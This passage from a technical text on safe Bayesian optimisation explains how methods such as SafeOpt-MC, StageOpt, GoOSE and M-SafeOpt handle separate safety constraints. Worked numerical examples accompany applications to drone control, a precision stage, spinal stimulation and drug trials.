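The kernel now also has to specify how strongly the different functions vary together. The simplest choice is a covariance of zero between any two of them, which amounts to a separate Gaussian process for each function. Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, describe the algorithm in this form. Berkenkamp and colleagues also allow a shared component. For one constraint, the covariances are:

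- k_f + k_fg between two values of f
- k_g + k_fg between two values of g
- k_fg between a value of f and a value of g.

If the models of performance f and safety margin g share a component, a measurement of f also changes the prediction for g. When their covariance k_fg is positive, as it is with ordinary kernels, an unexpectedly good score raises the predicted safety margin. If performance and safety conflict, the prediction should fall instead, so an engineer who expects a conflict should keep the models separate or use a kernel that allows negative covariances.

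### Certifying a setting against every limit

For each limit, the optimiser applies the same Lipschitz test as before. If ℓ_i(a) is the lower end of the interval for g_i at a safe setting a, another setting a′ passes the test for that limit if

ℓ_i(a) − L × |a − a′| ≥ 0.

The optimiser adds a′ to the safe set only if a′ passes for every limit. An extra limit can therefore shrink the safe set but never enlarge it.

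The optimiser may use different safe settings to check different limits. Suppose a machine has one limit on temperature and another on vibration, with L = 1 for both, and the safe set contains a = 3 and a = 5. At a = 3, the lower ends of the two margins are 1.0 for temperature and 0.4 for vibration. At a = 5, they are 0.3 and 1.2. The setting a = 4 is one unit from each, so the optimiser can use the measurement at a = 3 to check temperature (1.0 − 1 = 0) and the measurement at a = 5 to check vibration (1.2 − 1 = 0.2). Both checks pass, so it can certify a = 4, which it could not do from either measurement alone.

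SafeOpt-MC therefore counts a safe setting as an expander if an optimistic result for at least one limit would certify some setting outside the safe set for that limit. Suppose the machine's intervals are still too wide to certify a = 4 for either limit. A good result at a = 3 could certify a = 4 only for temperature, and a good result at a = 5 could certify it only for vibration. If an expander had to certify a setting for both limits by itself, neither a = 3 nor a = 5 would count, and the search might end without certifying a = 4.

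The looser definition wastes some tests, because a setting counts as an expander even when a different limit already rules out everything nearby. Zagorowska and colleagues use a stricter condition that requires an optimistic result to satisfy all the limits at once, which avoids the wasted tests but could miss cases like a = 4.

### Choosing the next test

The optimiser finds the potential maximisers as SafeOpt does, from the confidence intervals for f. The constraints affect this step only by determining which settings are in the safe set.

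The optimiser then compares all q + 1 intervals for every potential maximiser and expander, and tests the setting with the widest single interval. It may therefore test a setting whose score is already well estimated, because the temperature there is still uncertain.

According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, the optimiser usually does little at first except expand the safe set, because the most uncertain settings tend to lie at its edge. Once the measured margins come close to zero, it alternates between potential maximisers and expanders.

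### The running example with a separate limit

In the running example, f(a) = 10a − a² and g(a) = 3 − a. Suppose the lower end of the interval for g is 0.2 below the true value at every tested setting. The search starts from a = 1, where g = 2 and the lower end is 1.8. With L = 1, the optimiser can certify every setting up to a = 2.8.

It then tests a = 2.8. The true margin there is 0.2, so the lower end is zero and the optimiser can't certify any further settings. The best setting it can use is a = 2.8, with f = 20.16, whereas the best safe setting is a = 3, with f = 21. The settings between 2.8 and 3 are safe, but the optimiser can't measure g accurately enough to certify them. When safety meant only f(a) ≥ 5, the search went on to test a = 3.2 and broke the limit.

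If the engineer cautiously assumes L = 2, the same margin certifies only half the distance:

| Test | Setting a | f(a) | g(a) | Lower end for g | Safe set reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.00 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 15.39 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 17.98 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 2.575 |
| 4 | 2.575 | 19.12 | 0.425 | 0.225 | 2.6875 |

Each test halves the remaining distance to 2.8, so the edge of the safe set is within 0.01 of 2.8 after eight tests. The cautious constant slows the search but doesn't change the value it converges to. With a finite list of candidates, the constant also slightly reduces the final performance. If the candidates are 0.1 apart, the last steps are too short to reach the next candidate, and the search stops at a = 2.7, where f = 19.71.

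Berkenkamp and colleagues write one Lipschitz constant for all the functions to keep the notation simple, but each function can have its own. Using separate constants makes a large difference in this example, because f needs L = 10. If the engineer used that value for g as well, the search would advance one candidate at a time and stop at a = 1.9, with f = 15.39. She can avoid this loss by giving g its own constant, because certifying a setting doesn't depend on the slope of f.

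The safe set also grows step by step in the version without a Lipschitz constant, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used on the drone. With the kernel from the earlier example and exact measurements, a second test at a = 1.9 moves the edge of the safe set from about 1.94 to about 2.4.

Zagorowska and colleagues solved a similar problem with two parameters. The score was highest at the centre of a forbidden disc with a radius of about 0.45, and fell with the square of the distance from there. The best permitted settings were therefore on the edge of the disc, with a score of −0.20. A second limit kept the search inside a larger circle. Every setting the optimiser chose met both limits, and it finished about 0.49 from the centre, with a score of −0.24.

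### What the theorem guarantees

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things are true of the whole run:

- every test satisfies g_i(a) ≥ 0 for every limit i
- after n* tests, the recommended setting always scores within ε of the reachable optimum.

With ε = 0.2, the reachable optimum in the running example is a = 2.8, so the theorem guarantees a score of at least 20.16 − 0.2 = 19.96, which is 1.04 below the best safe score. Stopping short of the limit accounts for 0.84 of that gap. The multiplier here is 4, so 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 would have been a good estimate of this loss.

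The single probability δ covers every limit and every test. With a separate 95% guarantee for each of three limits, the probability of breaking at least one could be as high as 15%.

As with SafeOpt, n* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

n* / (β γ) ≥ C (|R| + 1) / ε².

The right-hand side has the same form as before. Each expansion of the safe set adds at least one of the |R| reachable settings, so the set can expand at most |R| times, and the proof allows a full batch of tests for each expansion. The noise term is C = 8 / log(1 + 1/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. C is about 1.7 for σ = 0.1 and 11.5 for σ = 1.

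On the left, γ is the largest amount of information that (q + 1)n* measurements could provide about the functions. It grows more slowly than the number of measurements for many common kernels, because later tests are close to earlier ones and reveal less. This is why the left-hand side eventually becomes large enough. The last term, β, sets the width of the confidence intervals at test n:

β^(1/2) = B + 4σ √(γ′ + 1 + log(1/δ)),

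where B is a bound on the complexity of the joined function and γ′ is the same measure of information for the tests before the nth. Asking for a smaller δ costs little. Reducing it from 5% to 0.5% adds only 2.3 under the square root.

Adding functions raises n* because it increases both γ and β. Suppose the functions are unrelated and equally hard to learn. Two limits and f make three functions, so there is three times as much to learn as with f alone, and γ triples. Since β also increases, the theorem requires more than three times as many tests, if everything else stays the same.

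Part of this increase comes from the method of proof. An actual test measures all the functions at the same setting, whereas the calculation of γ allows the optimiser to place each of the (q + 1)n* measurements wherever it is most informative. The bound is also very loose. In the running example, the settings run from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, so |R| = 31. If σ = 0.1, ε = 0.2, β = 9 and γ = 10, then n* is about 125,000, but the search above needed two tests. The theorem shows that the search succeeds eventually, but an engineer can't use it to plan a series of experiments.

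The first half of the theorem, the safety guarantee, still holds without the Lipschitz constant. If the confidence intervals are correct, every setting certified from its own interval is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues do not prove that this version explores everything it could reach. They also show that an engineer can calculate β from the information collected so far instead of the largest possible amount, which narrows the intervals and keeps the safety guarantee. Both halves of the theorem still depend on assumptions about the machine, such as a correct value for B.

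### What separate limits cost

The engineer has to measure every limited quantity in every test, but this does not always require a new sensor. In the drone experiments, the cameras that recorded the position also provided the angular velocity. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) worked with an industrial stage that moves a platform with sub-micrometre precision. They limited its vibration by analysing the frequencies in the velocity error, which the existing encoders supplied.

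She also has to choose a model for each function. The usual kernels need a noise level, a typical size for the function's values, and one length scale for each parameter. A length scale is roughly the distance over which the function changes noticeably. That is eight numbers for two parameters and two functions, and 18 for four parameters and three functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed these numbers before the search, with a length scale of 0.05 for the drone's tracking error and 0.2 for its angular velocity. They note that overly cautious choices, such as length scales that are too short, keep the search safe but mean it needs more data.

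When a setting's safety margin is small, the optimiser can need many tests to confirm that it is safe. For the angular velocity, they assumed a typical size of 0.25 radians per second and a noise level of 0.1. Suppose the true margin at some setting is 0.08 and the measurements average out at that value. With intervals of two standard deviations, the optimiser needs seven tests at that setting before the lower end of the interval rises above zero, or somewhat fewer if it has also tested nearby settings. The settings in the initial safe set don't have to pass this check, because the optimiser relies on the engineer's judgement that they are safe.

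#### Mismatched scales

The rule for choosing the next test compares the widths of intervals that may be in different units. Suppose f is in points and g is in metres, and the optimiser has two settings to choose from:

| Setting | Width for f | Width for g |
|---|---|---|
| Potential maximiser | 3 points | 0.1 metres |
| Expander | 1 point | 0.8 metres |

The largest number is 3, so the optimiser tests the potential maximiser. If the engineer records g in centimetres instead, the expander's width for g becomes 80, and the optimiser tests the expander, even though the machine hasn't changed.

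The accuracy ε has the same problem, because the theorem applies one value to every function. In the running example, an accuracy of 0.2 is less than 1% of the highest score but 10% of the safety margin at a = 1. For the drone, an accuracy of 0.1 radians per second would usually have used up the whole margin on angular velocity.

Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling either the data or the widths, using an estimate made before the search of how much each function varies. If f typically varies by 10 points and g by 1 metre, the potential maximiser's widths become 0.3 for f and 0.1 for g, and the expander's become 0.1 and 0.8. The optimiser then tests the expander regardless of which units are used.

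Real mismatches can be much larger. For the precision stage, Zagorowska and colleagues assumed a variance of 0.36 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the average position error and 10⁻⁴ for the vibration measure. The standard deviations are 0.000006 and 0.01, a ratio of almost 1,700. Without rescaling, the vibration measure would nearly always have the widest interval. This may do little harm in their case, because they used the same length scales for both functions. If the noise is also in proportion, vibration and position error are most uncertain at the same setting.

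#### Computing time

Without a Lipschitz constant, finding the expanders takes a lot of computation. For each safe setting, the optimiser adds an imaginary good result to the model and checks whether any setting outside the safe set would then count as safe. With four parameters and 20 possible values for each, there are 160,000 settings. If half of them are safe, the optimiser has to consider 6.4 billion pairs of safe and unsafe settings for every limit, and repeat this after each test.

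Zagorowska and colleagues ran into this problem when tuning four controller gains on the precision stage. They stopped the fixed-grid version after 50 tests and 253 minutes, when choosing a single new setting was taking 20 minutes. Most of the time went on finding expanders. Their grid-free version uses a numerical solver to search for a safe setting and an uncertified setting that a good result at the first would certify. It completed 100 tests in 37 minutes.

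SafeOpt without a grid produced a controller with less than half the average position error of the one from the manufacturer's automatic tuner, which took two minutes. The grid version produced a controller with more than twice the automatic tuner's error, though it had completed only half its tests and could not choose settings between the grid points. GoOSE, a related method that concentrates on potential maximisers, took 18 minutes, and its controller's error was about a third higher than that of SafeOpt without a grid.

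#### Safe settings that nobody needs

SafeOpt-MC may also spend tests on safe settings that don't help it improve the objective, because it finds expanders without using f. Suppose the range in the running example extended down to a = −20. The safety margin grows as a decreases, so with L = 1 the optimiser could certify the whole range by testing −0.8, −4.4 and −11.6. Their scores are about −9, −63 and −251. These tests are safe under g, but they bring the search no nearer to a = 3. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) criticise existing algorithms in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* for learning about the safety of decisions that are irrelevant to the objective.

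### A performance floor as one limit among several

An engineer who wants to rule out very poor performance can add a floor on the objective as an ordinary constraint. The optimiser then maximises the objective while keeping it above the floor. Zagorowska and colleagues did this on the precision stage, where they minimised the average position error and required every test to keep both that error and the vibration below fixed limits.

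Berkenkamp and colleagues did the same in their circle flights, with one constraint limiting the tracking error to 0.2 metres and another limiting the angular velocity about the two horizontal axes to 0.5 radians per second. The drone always pointed towards the centre of the circle, so this angular velocity would have been zero in perfect flight, and a large value was a sign of trouble.

The initial controller's time constant was too long, so the drone lagged behind the point it was meant to follow and flew too small a circle. SafeOpt-MC found a controller that let the drone follow the circle closely at 1 metre per second.

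They then looked for the highest speed at which the drone could still meet the same limits. They treated the speed as a context, a variable that affects the result but that the optimiser doesn't choose when it picks a setting, such as battery level. If they had added the speed to the objective, the optimiser would have explored the safe settings at every speed, which would have taken many more flights.

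They multiplied the kernel for the settings by a second kernel for the speeds, so that the model could use results from one speed to make predictions at another. Each result has the most influence on predictions for similar settings at similar speeds. At each stage they chose the highest speed at which the model could certify at least one setting as safe, ran the optimiser at that speed, and added the results to the model.

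The length scale for speed was 0.25 metres per second. If the speed kernel had the same form as the other kernels, results for the same setting had a correlation of about 0.85 at speeds 0.1 metres per second apart, 0.48 at speeds 0.25 apart, and only 0.03 at 1 and 1.8 metres per second. The first flights therefore gave the model almost no direct information about the highest speed, so its predictions there had to rely on flights at speeds in between.

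The safety guarantee extends to this procedure and covers all the speeds together, provided that the model can always certify at least one setting as safe at the chosen speed. If it can't, the optimiser has to stop until an engineer supplies a safe setting. The guarantee also depends on the speed kernel, because the first flight at each new speed relies entirely on results from other speeds.

In this way they reached 1.8 metres per second, but they could not go faster without breaking the performance floor. The acceleration needed to stay on the one-metre circle grows with the square of the speed, so it rose from 1 to 3.24 metres per second squared, and even the best setting only just met the limit on tracking error. Because the two limits were separate, an engineer willing to accept a larger tracking error could have relaxed that limit and tried a higher speed while still holding the drone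 to 0.5 radians per second.

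## How do separate limits change the trade-off between exploring and staying safe?

In a safe search, an engineer wants each test to teach her about the objective f, get good performance from the machine during the search, and enlarge the safe set so that later tests can try settings further out. One test rarely does all three well, so the optimiser has to divide its tests among them. The right division depends on whether the best settings lie near the edge of the safe set, and that is much harder to predict once safety has its own limits.

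### What a test at the edge is worth

Under coupled safety, one measurement of f serves all three purposes, because the score also gives the safety margin. Performance is worst at the edge of the truly safe region, so a test there is useful only for getting past a dip to a higher peak. Until the safe set reaches that edge, moving towards better scores also enlarges it.

With a separate limit, a rising score no longer means a rising safety margin. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) tested a method that looks for the maximum inside the current safe set without trying to enlarge it. On 50 random problems with two parameters and 100 tests each, it did about as well as SafeOpt when the objective and the safety constraint were the same function. When they drew the two functions independently, it did very poorly, while SafeOpt did as well as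 before. With a single function, the edges of the safe set were often promising places to look for the maximum, so the method enlarged the set by accident, but nothing directed it to the edges when the functions were independent.

The running example shows why no fixed rule for testing the edge of the safe set suits every objective. The limit is still g(a) = 3 − a, measurements are exact, the assumed Lipschitz constant for g is a cautious 2, and candidate settings are 0.05 apart from 1 to 3.5. A search that starts at a = 1 and always tests the edge of the safe set visits 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75, 2.85, 2.9 and 2.95, and then can't certify any more settings as safe. With f = 10a − a², each test gives the best score so far, and the last gives 20.80. With f = 4a − a², the second test reaches the peak of 4, and the five tests after it score less.

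Certifying settings beyond a = 2 is therefore a waste with the second objective, but two tests don't provide enough information to show this. Suppose the optimiser models f as in the earlier example with this objective, starting from a prediction of 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The last column of the table gives the highest upper end of the intervals for f at settings beyond the safe set.

| Settings tested | Certified up to | Best score so far | Highest plausible score beyond, up to a = 3.5 |
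|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10.3 |
| 1, 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 8.4 |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 | 3.6 |

The test at a = 2.5 scores lower than the previous one, but it is worth running because it shows that higher settings are unlikely to beat a score of 4. The next four tests, from 2.75 to 2.95, can only identify safe settings that nobody will use. If the objective is 10a − a² instead, the same four tests lead to the best safe setting.

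### Enlarging first and optimising second

SafeOpt-MC interleaves enlarging the safe set with optimising inside it. Sui and colleagues' StageOpt algorithm separates these into two stages. In the first, it tests only expanders, each time choosing the one whose safety margin is most uncertain, until it has estimated every expander's margin to within ε. In the second, it runs an ordinary optimisation method inside the safe set. Sui and colleagues used the upper-confidence rule of Srinivas and colleagues, but almost any other method would work. The objective has its own accuracy, ζ, so an engineer can require margin estimates accurate to within 0.1 metres and score estimates accurate to within 2 points.

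This order suits problems in which performance and safety have little in common, such as a robot's gripping force and its temperature. StageOpt never compares the width of an interval for f with the width of one for g, so the objective's units don't matter, though it still compares the safety limits with one another. The two stages can also use different measurements. Sui and colleagues suggest that doctors in a clinical trial could ask patients only about comfort in the first stage and start measuring the benefit later.

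Another advantage is that the safe set remains valid if the objective changes. In the example, an engineer who has certified everything up to a = 2.95 while tuning for 4a − a² can switch to 10a − a² without running another safety test. Finding all the safe settings may therefore be worth the effort for someone who expects to retune the same machine for several tasks.

The drawback is that StageOpt runs all seven tests in the example before it starts to optimise, whichever objective the engineer has chosen. If she can run only five tests, it never reaches the second stage. Interleaving is a better choice for a search that might end early, because it uses some of its tests on promising settings throughout.

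#### The evidence for StageOpt

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on artificial functions of two parameters, using a 25-by-25 grid of settings. Some problems had one safety function and others had three, which varied over different distances. The safety functions had a tenth of the objective's amplitude. For each type of problem, they drew 30 random combinations of objective and safety functions and started each from 10 random safe settings, with 100 tests per run. StageOpt moved to its second stage when the safe set had not grown for 10 tests, or after 80 tests at the latest.

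With only one safety function, the simplest case, the two algorithms did about equally well. Over all the settings, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached its best score sooner. The difference in amplitude between the objective and the safety functions helped StageOpt. If SafeOpt compares unscaled widths, the objective's intervals are about ten times as wide as the safety intervals and largely determine which tests it chooses. Some of StageOpt's lead may therefore come from this mismatch in scale rather than from the order of its stages, and rescaling the data might reduce that lead.

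They also tried the method of Gelbart and colleagues, which limits the risk of each test separately. To hold the total risk over 100 tests to 10%, they had to allow only a 0.1% risk per test. The method then searched so cautiously that it failed to find the best setting.

In the far more demanding clinical test, researchers looked for patterns of spinal stimulation that helped a patient paralysed in all four limbs to grip. They ran 564 trials over 10 weeks. In each trial, they used one pattern on an array of 32 electrodes and searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes for the combination that worked best with it. Benefit was hard to measure numerically, so they used a version of StageOpt that learns from comparisons between patterns. This was easy to do because they only had to change the second stage.

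StageOpt sampled no unsafe patterns. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. A patient who could manage only 200 trials would have gone through most of the exploration but benefited little from it.

This is strong evidence that the method can be used on a person, but weaker evidence that the two stages made it succeed, because there was only one patient and no other algorithm to compare with. Sui and colleagues also point out that their model assumes the patient's response to stimulation stays the same. Ten weeks of rehabilitation might well improve someone's grip, which would make the later patterns look better than the earlier ones.

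### Enlarging only towards promising settings

Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE to avoid learning about safe settings that nobody needs. It works as an addition to an ordinary optimiser that takes no account of safety. The optimiser proposes a setting, and GoOSE decides whether the machine may try it:

1. GoOSE keeps two sets. One contains the settings it can certify as safe, and the other, larger one contains every setting that might still turn out to be safe.
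2. The ordinary optimiser proposes the setting it would most like to test from the larger set.
3. If GoOSE can already certify that setting, the machine tests it and the optimiser learns its score.
4. If not, GoOSE looks for uncertified settings on the way to the proposal. It picks the nearest one that a good result inside the safe set could certify, and measures g at the most uncertain setting that could do so.
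5. It repeats this until it can certify the proposal, or until it has shown that no certified steps can reach it at the chosen accuracy. In that case it removes the proposal from the larger set and the optimiser has to propose something else.

In the example with f = 4a − a², the ordinary optimiser first proposes a = 3.5, where the upper end is 10.3. That setting is unsafe, but no measurement has shown this yet, so GoOSE tests the edge at a = 2. The proposal stays at 3.5, and GoOSE tests a = 2.5. If each test returns the score as well as the margin, the optimiser now proposes a setting close to a = 2, which is already in the safe set, so GoOSE skips the four wasted tests. With f = 10a − a², the proposals would stay beyond the edge, and GoOSE would keep testing towards the limit, as StageOpt does.

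In the worst case, GoOSE needs about as many safety measurements as SafeOpt, because the ordinary optimiser's proposals may require it to explore the whole safe region. Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE stays safe with high probability. They also prove that, after a limited number of safety measurements, the ordinary optimiser makes the same choices as if it had been given the safe set at the start, so any guarantees it had still hold.

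#### The evidence for GoOSE

In tests on 40 random functions of one parameter and 10 of two, GoOSE had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt, and its lead was larger with two parameters. The larger lead fits the geometry of the safe set. A safe range on a line has only two ends, however many settings it contains. If the safe set fills a grid of 25 by 25 settings, 96 of the 625 lie on its edge, and most of those are far from the best setting.

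However, these functions served as both the objective and the constraint, so the objective was always at its worst safe value on the edge of the true safe region. This favours an algorithm that explores near the edge only when necessary. The comparison does not show how GoOSE performs when the best setting lies on the limit set by a separate constraint.

Their other experiments do keep safety separate, but involve finding a path rather than tuning a machine. The algorithm has to find the best safe route between two places on a map. On 800 artificial maps, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements to find a route than SMDP, an earlier method that explores all the safe ground it can reach. They then simulated a rover on real terrain data from Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25. The table gives the results over 64 scenarios as a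 share of SMDP's figures, and includes SEO, a method that looks for a good route but can't guarantee finding one.

| Relative to SMDP | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first route | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of travelling while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but SEO travelled far less because it accounts for distance when exploring, which this form of GoOSE doesn't. The experiment didn't include SafeOpt or StageOpt, so it doesn't show how GoOSE compares with them. On the precision stage that Zagorowska and colleagues tuned, SafeOpt without a grid found the better controller.

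#### When the objective points the wrong way

GoOSE uses the model of f to choose where to check safety, so a poor model can stop it from exploring. For example, the earlier objective falls from 8 at a = 2 to 3 at a = 5, then rises to 12 at a = 9.5, and a separate limit might allow every setting up to 10. If the engineer assumes that f is about 0 with a standard deviation of 7, the upper end of the interval far from any test is 14. The ordinary optimiser then proposes distant settings, and GoOSE gradually crosses the dip. If she assumes a standard deviation of 3, the upper end is 6, which is less than the 8 already found, and the search stays near a = 2.

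StageOpt would cross the dip in both cases because it picks expanders without using f, and it would measure the score along the way. GoOSE is therefore the better choice when tests are scarce, the safe region is large and the engineer trusts her assumptions about performance. When she knows little about the objective, StageOpt's extra tests at the edge of the safe region help guard against wrong assumptions about performance.

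### Choosing the test that reveals most

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all favour settings with wide confidence intervals. The width measures uncertainty about a setting, but the engineer would rather know how much she will learn by testing it. Bottero and colleagues choose settings by how much information a test would provide.

Uncertainty about whether an uncertified setting is safe can be measured in bits. It is 1 bit when the model gives the setting a 50% chance of being safe, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A test that will move the probability from 50% to either 90% or 10% therefore gains 0.53 bits of information. For each safe setting, the algorithm calculates how much information a test there would give, on average, about the safety of each other setting, and takes the largest value.

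It also calculates how much a test at each safe setting would reveal about the highest score available in the safe set. It then runs the test expected to reveal the most about either safety or that maximum. It has no separate stages and keeps no explicit list of expanders. The search moves to the edge of the safe set when tests there would be informative, and otherwise returns to the interior.

They illustrate the switch with a function of one parameter that served as both objective and constraint. The function had a modest peak on one side of the starting point. On the other side, it stayed barely above the safety threshold for a long stretch before rising to a higher peak. Their algorithm first learned the value of the modest peak, then crossed the long stretch once there was little more to learn near that peak. SafeOpt took longer when its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low, whereas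 the new algorithm doesn't use one.

On the random problems described above, the information rule performed about as well as SafeOpt, whether or not the objective and the constraint were the same. It did better when some measurements were noisier than others. Suppose g has a standard deviation of 1 at each of two settings, but the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at the first and 2 at the second. SafeOpt treats the two settings as equally useful, even though a single test would cut the standard deviation of g to 0.10 at the first and only to 0.89 at the second.

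Bottero and colleagues tested this on problems with four and six parameters. Each had two equally good peaks on opposite sides of the starting point, with a different noise level on each side. Over 30 runs, their algorithm got closer to the best score than SafeOpt-style methods, which split their tests about evenly between the two sides and stayed near the start.

The method takes a lot of computation because it searches for the best pair of settings, one to test and one to learn about, so a problem with six parameters becomes a search over twelve. For the larger problems, the researchers made this manageable by searching along one randomly chosen line at a time. Measuring everything in bits also doesn't fully solve the problem of mismatched scales, because they say the comparison between safety and performance works best when f and g share the same scale. Judging by these results, an engineer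 with even noise and only two or three parameters has little to gain over SafeOpt.

### What exploration costs along the way

In a drug trial, every test is somebody's treatment, so performance during the trial matters as much as the final result, whereas for a drone in a laboratory only the final controller matters. Regret measures performance during the search, here as the total performance lost compared with always using the best safe setting.

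Enlarging the safe set can add a lot of regret, because a test at the edge may be safe and still perform badly. In the running example, SafeOpt-MC could certify the range down to a = −20 with three tests, but those tests would add about 386 points of regret. SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt are guaranteed to make a good recommendation after enough tests, but their guarantees don't limit the total regret during testing.

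To guarantee low regret, a researcher has to limit both the number of tests used for safety and how much regret each one adds. Two approaches do this under different assumptions.

#### A large and varied starting set

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) proposes SGP-UCB, which also has two phases. The first tests settings chosen at random from the initial safe set, and the second follows the upper-confidence rule among the settings the algorithm can certify as safe. Because the first phase never leaves the initial safe set, the settings in that set must be varied enough to reveal how g behaves elsewhere.

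If the first phase lasts T′ tests and no two settings differ in performance by more than B, the total regret over T tests is, with high probability, at most

B × T′ + √(C T β γ).

C depends only on the noise, while β and γ are the usual terms for the width of the intervals and the information available. The second term is what an ordinary optimiser would pay even if it knew the safe set. The first is the price of learning about safety. For a simple constraint, such as a linear one, they set the length of the first phase at

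T′ = 8σ²β / (vε²),

unless a minimum that doesn't depend on ε is larger. Here σ is the noise, ε is the margin that the best setting must have to count, and v measures how varied the starting settings are. With σ = 0.1, β = 50, v = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the first phase takes 1,000 tests. If B is 10, it can cost up to 10,000 points. Holding β fixed, that is 5 points per test in a run of 2,000 and only 0.1 in a run of 100,000. The algorithm suits a system that makes many decisions, such as one that recommends products, much better than a robot that can manage only 50 tests.

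SGP-UCB's most demanding requirement is its starting set. A linear constraint with d parameters needs only d settings that vary in different directions, but for the smooth kernels engineers usually use, the number needed grows very quickly with d. In exchange, SGP-UCB needs no Lipschitz constant, and Amani and colleagues can measure regret against the best of all settings with a margin of at least ε, not just the best reachable one.

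Their simulations, with 100 candidate settings and 500 tests, support this. With a small starting set, SGP-UCB performed poorly because its random tests revealed too little. With a medium-sized set, StageOpt did well by comparison. SGP-UCB performed best only when the starting set was large. A version with no first phase did badly in all three cases because it never enlarged the safe set properly, and its regret per test was almost as high at the end as at the beginning. Trying to save regret by never exploring the limits therefore increased it in the long run, which agrees with what Bottero and colleagues found for independent functions.

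#### One variable that always makes things riskier

Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, instead assume two things about the constraint: raising one variable, such as the dose of a drug, always reduces the safety margin, and setting that variable to zero is safe whatever the other variables are. Both assumptions come from their earlier work on toxicity, but the objective is now a separate function that need not follow any such pattern.

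They also assume that the engineer knows the fastest rate at which the score can rise with the dose and the slowest rate at which the margin can shrink. Together these rates limit how much score the optimiser can lose by stopping short of the true limit. If it is uncertain about the margin by 0.2, and the margin shrinks by at least 1 per unit of dose, the true limit is at most 0.2 units further on. If the score rises by at most 10 per unit, the optimiser loses at most 2 points. The running example has these rates, and a search that stopped at a = 2.8 lost 0.84 points.

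Their regret bound therefore contains the factor

1 + (fastest rise in score) / (slowest fall in margin).

The ratio is a cautious version of the multiplier, which is the same quotient measured at the best safe setting. In the running example the multiplier is 4 and the ratio is 10. If the margin shrank by only 0.1 per unit in some places, the ratio would be 100, because a small error about safety could make the search miss a long stretch of better settings. Losalka and Scarlett argue that some requirement of this kind is unavoidable in general.

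Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, uses the rates to decide when to stop enlarging the safe range. In the earlier example, f = 4a − a², the score rises by at most 4 per unit of a. At a = 2.5 the score is 3.75 and the margin is 0.5, so the limit is at most 0.5 away and the score there is at most 3.75 + 4 × 0.5 = 5.75. This is more than the 4 already found, so the optimiser continues. At a = 2.85 the same calculation gives 3.28 + 0.6 = 3.88, which is less than 4, so it stops. If there are other variables, such as the dose of a second drug, the algorithm also drops any of their values that can no longer lead to the best result.

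M-SafeOpt was tested in a simulated trial of two drugs whose combined toxicity rises with both doses, while the benefit peaks at intermediate doses and then falls. It tested no unsafe combination, and its average regret kept falling as the trial went on. SafeOpt-MC kept testing poor combinations near the safety limit, and a method that always tests the most uncertain safe setting kept testing poor combinations throughout the safe region. Both of these methods were good at identifying the best dose of one drug for each dose of the other, but the simulated patients received worse treatment during the trial than they did under M-SafeOpt.

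The assumption is natural for doses, since more of a toxic drug is rarely safer. It fits the quadrotor less well, because extra damping could make a setting safer, and neither parameter had an obvious zero value that was safe whatever the other parameter was set to.

### When the optimiser can observe only part of the constraint

All the methods so far measure every safety margin, however noisily, but sometimes part of a margin can't be measured. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) consider a trial in which a new treatment must not be much worse for a patient than the standard one would have been. The doctors see how the patient responds to the new treatment, but not how the same patient would have responded to the standard one.

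The doctors can't observe what standard care would have achieved for a patient who got the new treatment, so they use a cautious estimate. They fit a predictor to data on patients who had standard care, then check it on other such patients and record how far the real results exceeded the predictions. Suppose it predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, and 99% of the recorded errors were 5 points or less. The doctors can then take 17 as an upper bound on what standard care would have achieved. If the new treatment lowers the pressure by 16 points and they tolerate a shortfall of 3, the margin is 16 − 17 + 3 = 2, and the treatment passes.

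With a worse predictor, whose errors ran up to 10 points, the bound would be 22 and the margin −3, so the same response to the same treatment would count as a violation. Uncertainty about standard care reduces the margin, as sensor noise does, but further tests of the new treatment can't reduce that uncertainty.

Avery and colleagues also relax the demand that every test be safe. They let the engineer choose a rate of violations, such as 1% of tests, and subtract an allowance for cases where the upper bound is wrong. The algorithm widens its confidence intervals when violations exceed the target and narrows them when they fall below it, which lets it explore more boldly. In experiments with a simulated chemical reaction and with film ratings, it improved the objective while keeping to the chosen rate. This approach would suit a mild side effect but not the chemical reactor, where one violation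 could be a disaster.

The method can use standard-care data from one hospital in a trial at another with older patients. It weights each earlier patient by how common their age group is at the new hospital compared with the first. If people over 70 make up 20% of patients at the first hospital and 40% at the second, each of their results counts double, and everyone else's counts for three quarters. The correction works only for differences that the doctors have recorded, such as age.

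If the patients change gradually during the trial, old data on standard care go out of date. In that case, Avery and colleagues give standard care at every other step, only to keep the comparison current. Those steps are safe by definition, but they leave only half of the trial for testing new treatments.

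## How far can the safety guarantees be trusted?

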